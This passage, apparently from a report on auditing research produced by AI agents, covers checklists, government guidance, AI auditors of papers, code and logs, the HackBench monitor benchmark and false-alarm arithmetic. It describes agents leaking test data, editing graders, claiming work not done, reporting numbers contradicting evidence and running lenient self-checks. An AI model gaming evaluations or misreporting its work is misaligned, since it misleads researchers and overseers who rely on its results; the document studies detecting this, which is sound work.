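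According to *REFORMS*, the checklists that conferences typically use for papers on machine-learning methods focus more on whether others can reproduce an experiment. Reproducing the invented project exactly would give 95% again. Any checklist also depends on honest and informed answers, and an agent that fills one in for its own study may repeat the mistake it made in the study.

Government guidance is newer and covers less of what agents do. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a voluntary draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers choosing a test, running it and reporting the results. NAAIMES built on it in July. Besides the separate data sets and human comparison, it calls for full logs, including those of AI judges, and a record of the model version, code version and settings behind each result. But it is written for evaluators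 who use existing tests and doesn't cover how to build new ones. It also excludes tests of agents, although it says many of its practices apply to them. This guidance therefore largely doesn't cover an agent that writes the test for its own detector.

Developers can also submit models to NIST's AI Technology Evaluation program for scoring on data they never see, according to the program's *FAQs*. The program was due to start in summer 2026 with quantum devices, genomics and video. NIST warns that results on its small set of tasks may not carry over to new data.

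### Whether strict rules hold agents back

The main objection to these checks is that agents work best without a prescribed workflow. Wen and colleagues found that agents got worse results when they had to follow a fixed sequence of proposing, planning, coding, testing and training. Agents with a fixed sequence went straight from an untested idea to a full experiment, while agents without one first designed a small test of the idea. This finding comes from development logs, and the team didn't confirm it at full scale.

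Rules can also forbid legitimate work. CAISI told agents in a cybersecurity test not to look up more information about a software flaw. Human researchers would normally download the software's source code and study it, so CAISI rewrote the rule to allow that and ban only published analyses and attacks. Requiring a time gap between training and validation data helps with overlapping financial returns but needlessly discards data when the rows are independent.

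But the rules that Wen and colleagues found harmful told agents how to do research, while most of the checks here concern only how the team scores that research. Wen and colleagues' agents worked freely even though the labels were on another server. Limiting feedback may not hurt results much either. In Park and Choi's pilot, agents that learned only whether a change was accepted averaged 110.0, compared with 113.0 for agents that also saw the measurements.

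Human labels cost more, but the expense is modest compared with the research itself. The invented project needs 800 of them, which would take about 53 hours and cost $1,600 at an assumed $30 an hour. That is roughly a tenth of the $18,000 that Wen and colleagues spent on their main run. The delay may matter more, because an agent that can test a new version every half hour would wait days for people to label a sample. The laboratory can avoid most of that wait by letting the agent use M's labels during development and using human labels only for the version it intends to report.

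## Audits of code, logs and papers before a result is reported

Checks built into a pipeline cover only the faults somebody expected. After a run, a reviewer can still examine its outputs, usually a paper, the code and the agent's logs. How many faults the reviewer finds depends heavily on which of these they get. AI reviewers can also raise more false alarms than people have time to check.

### What the paper leaves out

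Luo and colleagues measured how much an AI audit depends on the materials the auditor is given. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects by the two AI scientist systems they had tested, with the fault present in half of the projects. They gave the auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, either the paper alone or the paper with the code and logs, and prompted it for a yes-or-no answer on one named fault at a time.

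| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with code and logs | Faulty projects flagged, with code and logs | Sound projects flagged, with code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy or unrepresentative datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Selective or unsuitable metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting the best test result | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
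| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. For leakage, this may be because the papers contained no sign of the fault. To create the leaks, the researchers edited the code so that test data entered the training set and changed the logs to match, but they describe no change to the papers. Real leaks can be just as invisible in the paper, as in the civil war studies that Kapoor and Narayanan reanalyzed.

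The comparison adds code and logs at the same time, so it doesn't show which helped more. They probably help reveal different faults. A bad data split is visible in the code, while the logs show how many versions the agent tried before it reported the best one.

The auditor also knew which fault to look for, whereas a laboratory would have to ask about all four. If false alarms for different faults are independent, only 23% of sound projects would avoid a flag on all four questions.

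The *Audit Summary* from Agents4Science, a conference for research written by AI, describes a fault visible only in the code. An agent had trained a three-layer network to choose actions, but the evaluation code ignored the first two layers. The main results and the robustness tests relied on this code, so they may not reflect what the network had learned.

### One command among hundreds

Logs help only if the auditor can find the relevant commands in them. HackBench, which Li and colleagues at Meta released in October 2026, tests whether an AI monitor can do this, using 169 full traces from 13 machine-learning research tasks. The median trace has over a million characters and 264 commands, and the median number of offending commands is one. For example, an agent may add the test set to its training data, or edit the grader to keep only the best random seed's score instead of the average.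 The monitor has to identify every offending command by its number.

The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, had an average F1 of 64.9 out of 100. It found 72.6% of the offending commands in an average trace, and 69.7% of the commands it flagged were offending. The weakest monitor, GLM-5.2, had an F1 of 32.3.

HackBench's scoring is strict. If a monitor names the right command and the two next to it, its F1 for that trace is 50, although a person who read all three commands would find the cheating immediately. A low score therefore doesn't mean the monitor failed to notice anything wrong. HackBench also can't measure how often a monitor would accuse an honest agent, because every trace contains cheating.

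Models produced most of the answer key. In 41 of the traces, the agents had cheated on their own. GPT-5.6 Sol screened traces for these cases, and people then audited them. For the other 128, GLM-5.2 inserted cheating into real traces and changed the later outputs to match. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 checked the results, and people decided only the cases where those two models disagreed.

All four of these models were also among the eight monitors tested, but they gained no obvious advantage. The top two monitors had no part in making the key, and GLM-5.2 came last even though it had written the planted commands. The key can still contain the models' mistakes. If GPT-5.6 Sol overlooked a natural case, the human auditors never saw that case. If a trace contains cheating that nobody labeled, a monitor that finds it gets a lower precision score.

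### Why another benchmark reports 99%

AI checkers did much better in a benchmark from the University of Zurich. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) studied checkers for economics papers on the effects of taxes, laws and other policies. Their project had generated 1,000 such papers between January and April 2026, too many to check by hand. They wrote a list of possible errors called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) and measured how many known errors each checker found. The best checker found about 30% of them eighteen months earlier, about 83% by February 2026 and 99% in July.

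The 99% on CRED belongs to Codex 5.6 Sol, apparently the same GPT-5.6 Sol that found only 68.6% of the offending commands in HackBench. The two results don't conflict, because CRED measures whether a checker detects an error of a listed type in a paper, while HackBench requires it to identify the exact command in a log that is usually far longer than a paper. HackBench's planted offenses are also covert and often spread over several steps.

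The 99% is also only a recall figure. A checker that called every sentence an error would have a recall of 100%. F1 penalizes false alarms, and on HackBench only 54.8% of the commands that GPT-5.6 Sol named were correct. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision separately, using the older Codex 5.5, so the model with 99% recall has no matching precision figure.

The 99% figure also does not apply to papers with several errors, where Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall falls. They found that the checkers' confidence scores are too unreliable to use in deciding when a person can skip the review.

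*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten papers. The paper says its most important limitation is that planted errors may differ from those that occur naturally. AI reviewers may be good at catching obvious errors and bad at catching the common or serious ones. Measuring their precision would also require experts to check every flag by hand, including flags for errors that don't exist.

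### Faults in 135 papers by agents

Natural faults were common in *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark led by Carnegie Mellon University. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and say what a good one would have to achieve. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, producing 135 papers with code and logs. GPT-6 Astra judged every submission four times against detailed criteria covering integrity, completeness and the scientist's own standard.

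None of the 135 submissions met all the criteria, and 114 failed on integrity. In 90 of them the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it hadn't done. In 23, the agent used held-out data during development. Many submissions had more than one of these faults.

A submission failed if it failed even one criterion. If passing 90% of the integrity criteria had been enough, 104 submissions would still have failed.

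The judge is a bigger concern, because GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine authors. Eleven of its 15 papers passed the integrity check, compared with six for the next best agent. Lee and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge on 52 submissions, but they report only how consistent each judge was. Astra gave the same integrity verdict all four times for 86.5% of the submissions, and Opus did so for 69.2%. These figures don't measure whether Astra favored its own papers.

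The team also compared the automated verdicts with the scientists' opinions. The scientists read three follow-ups to their own papers without knowing which agent had written each one, and the team split the scientists' comments into separate criticisms.

| What the scientists criticized | Criticisms | Automated judge agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to meet the goal | 41 | 41 (100%) |
| Major weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 104 (78%) |
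| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 35 (48%) |

The last column counts a criticism only if the criteria covered it and the judge reached the same assessment. The comparison measures how often the judge misses what a scientist would criticize, but not how often it finds fault with something sound, so some of the 114 failures could be false alarms.

Auditing was much faster than producing the research. The agents took 1,943 hours to write the 135 submissions, and the evaluation took 63.

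### Tracing a number and running the code

*A Society of AI Scientists*, by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, reports a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. Maier (2026) gives a detailed account in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the output files behind them. When agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

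Such a ledger can expose an invented or miscopied number, but a number that matches its output file can still be wrong if the program that produced it was faulty. One laboratory founded a journal for the agents' papers. Its AI editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer, another program looked up the answer key, and the third study's prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.

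After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked test answers and withdrew it. Without the leaked answers, the submission's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and was no longer statistically significant.

The editor had turned to the code only because the journal's usual referees were unavailable. Those referees read only the text and caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The objection may still have had some basis, since the corrected versions disclosed the limitation. But the referees objected to both versions almost equally often, so their reviews would give an editor little help in choosing between them.

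A guest editor tested 276 of the referees' criticisms by turning them into scripts and running them on the saved data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. Criticisms based on the text can therefore be useful leads, but their severity labels are a poor guide to which ones to test.

A simple program is sometimes a better auditor than a language model. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested agents on airline and retail customer service tasks. In 11 cases, an agent made a forbidden change to a database. An AI judge that read the transcripts passed at least ten of these cases, and a stronger judge passed six. A program that checked whether a change had occurred against whether one was expected caught all 11. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. The first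 judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time.

A pipeline can make rerunning the code part of its normal review. In Fujimura's *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer from another model family reruns each study from its records before the agent revises the paper. All five reported runs ended with a paper whose results others could recompute. But the outside AI reviewers that judged the papers' quality read only the papers, so their assessments give little evidence about faults in the code.

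### What the flags mean in a batch of 1,000 runs

An auditor's accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of faulty and sound projects can be a poor guide to its usefulness in a laboratory. Suppose a laboratory audits 1,000 runs, and 100 of them have leakage. An auditor with the detection and false-positive rates from Luo and colleagues' experiment would flag 83 of the faulty runs and 198 (22%) of the 900 sound ones. Only 30% of its 281 flags would be correct.

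If a share *π* of the runs is faulty, and the auditor has recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of flags that are right is

*πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

| Faulty runs per 1,000 | Recall | False-alarm rate | Faults found | Faults missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 22% | 8 | 2 | 218 | 4% |
| 100 | 83% | 22% | 83 | 17 | 198 | 30% |
| 500 | 83% | 22% | 415 | 85 | 110 | 79% |
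| 100 | 99% | 22% | 99 | 1 | 198 | 33% |
| 100 | 83% | 2% | 83 | 17 | 18 | 82% |

Raising recall from 83% to 99% hardly changes how likely a flag is to be correct, because most flags still come from the much larger group of sound runs. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 2% raises that likelihood far more. A laboratory therefore can't judge whether an auditor will be useful from a recall of 99% alone.

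False alarms matter even more when faults are rare. In Anthropic's second alignment study, its monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. An auditor with a 22% false-alarm rate would have wrongly flagged about 340 of the other 1,562.

An imperfect auditor can still save people a lot of work. In the example with 100 faulty runs, people would have to read 281 flagged runs to find 83 faults, instead of about 830 runs picked at random. Reading the flagged runs at half an hour each would take about 140 hours, including 99 hours on sound runs. The fault rate is 2.4% among the 719 unflagged runs, compared with 10% in the whole batch.

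The laboratory can also estimate the fault rate from the number of flags, with the formula

(share of runs flagged − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

For 281 flags this gives (0.281 − 0.22) / (0.83 − 0.22), or 10%. But the answer depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which Luo and colleagues measured on 100 sound projects, leaving a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The same 281 flags would mean that 20% of the runs were faulty if the true rate were 14%, and almost none if it were 28%. The laboratory therefore has to measure the rates on its own runs, with people checking a sample.

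### Auditors that share the author's blind spots

A second auditor could check each flag, and a person would then read only the flags it confirms. If it has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently, it will confirm about 69 of the 83 correct flags and 44 of the 198 false ones. The share of correct flags then rises from 30% to 61%, but the laboratory misses 14 more faults. If the second auditor makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it will confirm all 281 flags, and the share will stay at 30%.

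Two related auditors can also miss the same faults. An independent second auditor with the same recall, checking the unflagged runs, would find about 14 of the 17 leaks that the first auditor missed, but an identical auditor would find none.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes how a flawed step in a mathematical proof can pass if the model that proposes the proof and the model that checks it both accept the step. Its author treats a failed attempt to refute a claim as evidence for the claim, but not as proof. Some of the project's numerical checks used only one random seed, which could also have hidden a problem.

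An auditor can miss the same error as the author because it uses the author's files. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two settings, but the script that launched the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, but the program took its list of experiments from the launch script. It reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent kept relying on this result in later reviews. A checker that took its list from the original plan would have found the missing experiments.

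Such lenient checking was the most common problem when Lee and colleagues read 64 of the agents' traces themselves. They found it in 58.

Giving one agent the role of reviewer doesn't solve this problem either. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes a team in a protein design competition that used separate agents to coordinate, carry out and review the work. The reviewer helped, but it shared assumptions with the other agents and could still miss their errors. About two-thirds of the 936 agents in the twelve-week experiment ran on Claude models, and Maier notes that agents from the same model family shared blind spots.

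Rerunning the code, comparing its output with the original plan and testing it on new data rely less on what any model notices.

### What people should still check

People can't read everything that agents produce. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes agents that wrote research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas within weeks. The researchers estimate that a full review would take them months.

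How a laboratory chooses runs for human review determines what it needs from the monitor. Apollo Research (2026) distinguishes two cases in its work on monitors for coding agents. If people have time to read the 50 worst runs, the monitor only has to rank the runs correctly. If every run with a severity score above 8 goes to a person, the scores have to be accurate.

People also need to read a random sample of the runs that the monitor didn't flag, to find out what it misses. In the example above, 17 of the 719 unflagged runs have a leak. If people read 60 of the unflagged runs, they have a 22% chance of finding no leaks. If they read 150, the chance falls to about 2%. They can also read a random sample of the flagged runs to estimate how many flags are right.

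*Beyond fabrication* (2026), a follow-up study of misattributed numbers in the 135 papers, reports that the judge in *Into the Unknown* gave a written reason for each verdict and pointed to the evidence. Reviewers can use such notes to check a verdict quickly. If a run wasn't flagged, they still have to look through the code and logs, because the notes may leave out a fault.

Some audit decisions require knowledge of the task. Li and colleagues describe how the evaluation group METR audited agents competing to train a language model as fast as possible. Some agents froze parts of the model or stopped training as soon as it reached the target. METR needed the competition's maintainer to distinguish these fragile gains from legitimate improvements.

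People should also read the conclusions of any study that could affect an important decision, even if every number in it is right. In the 936-agent experiment, 552 abstracts reported null results, and 68% of those treated a result that wasn't statistically significant as proof of no effect. Suppose a model deceives users in 12 of 100 conversations before a safety treatment and 8 of 100 after it. The difference isn't significant, but the data are compatible with effects ranging from a 12-point reduction to a 4-point increase. Tracing both numbers to the output files would confirm that they are correct, but it wouldn't reveal that the claim of no effect is unsupported.
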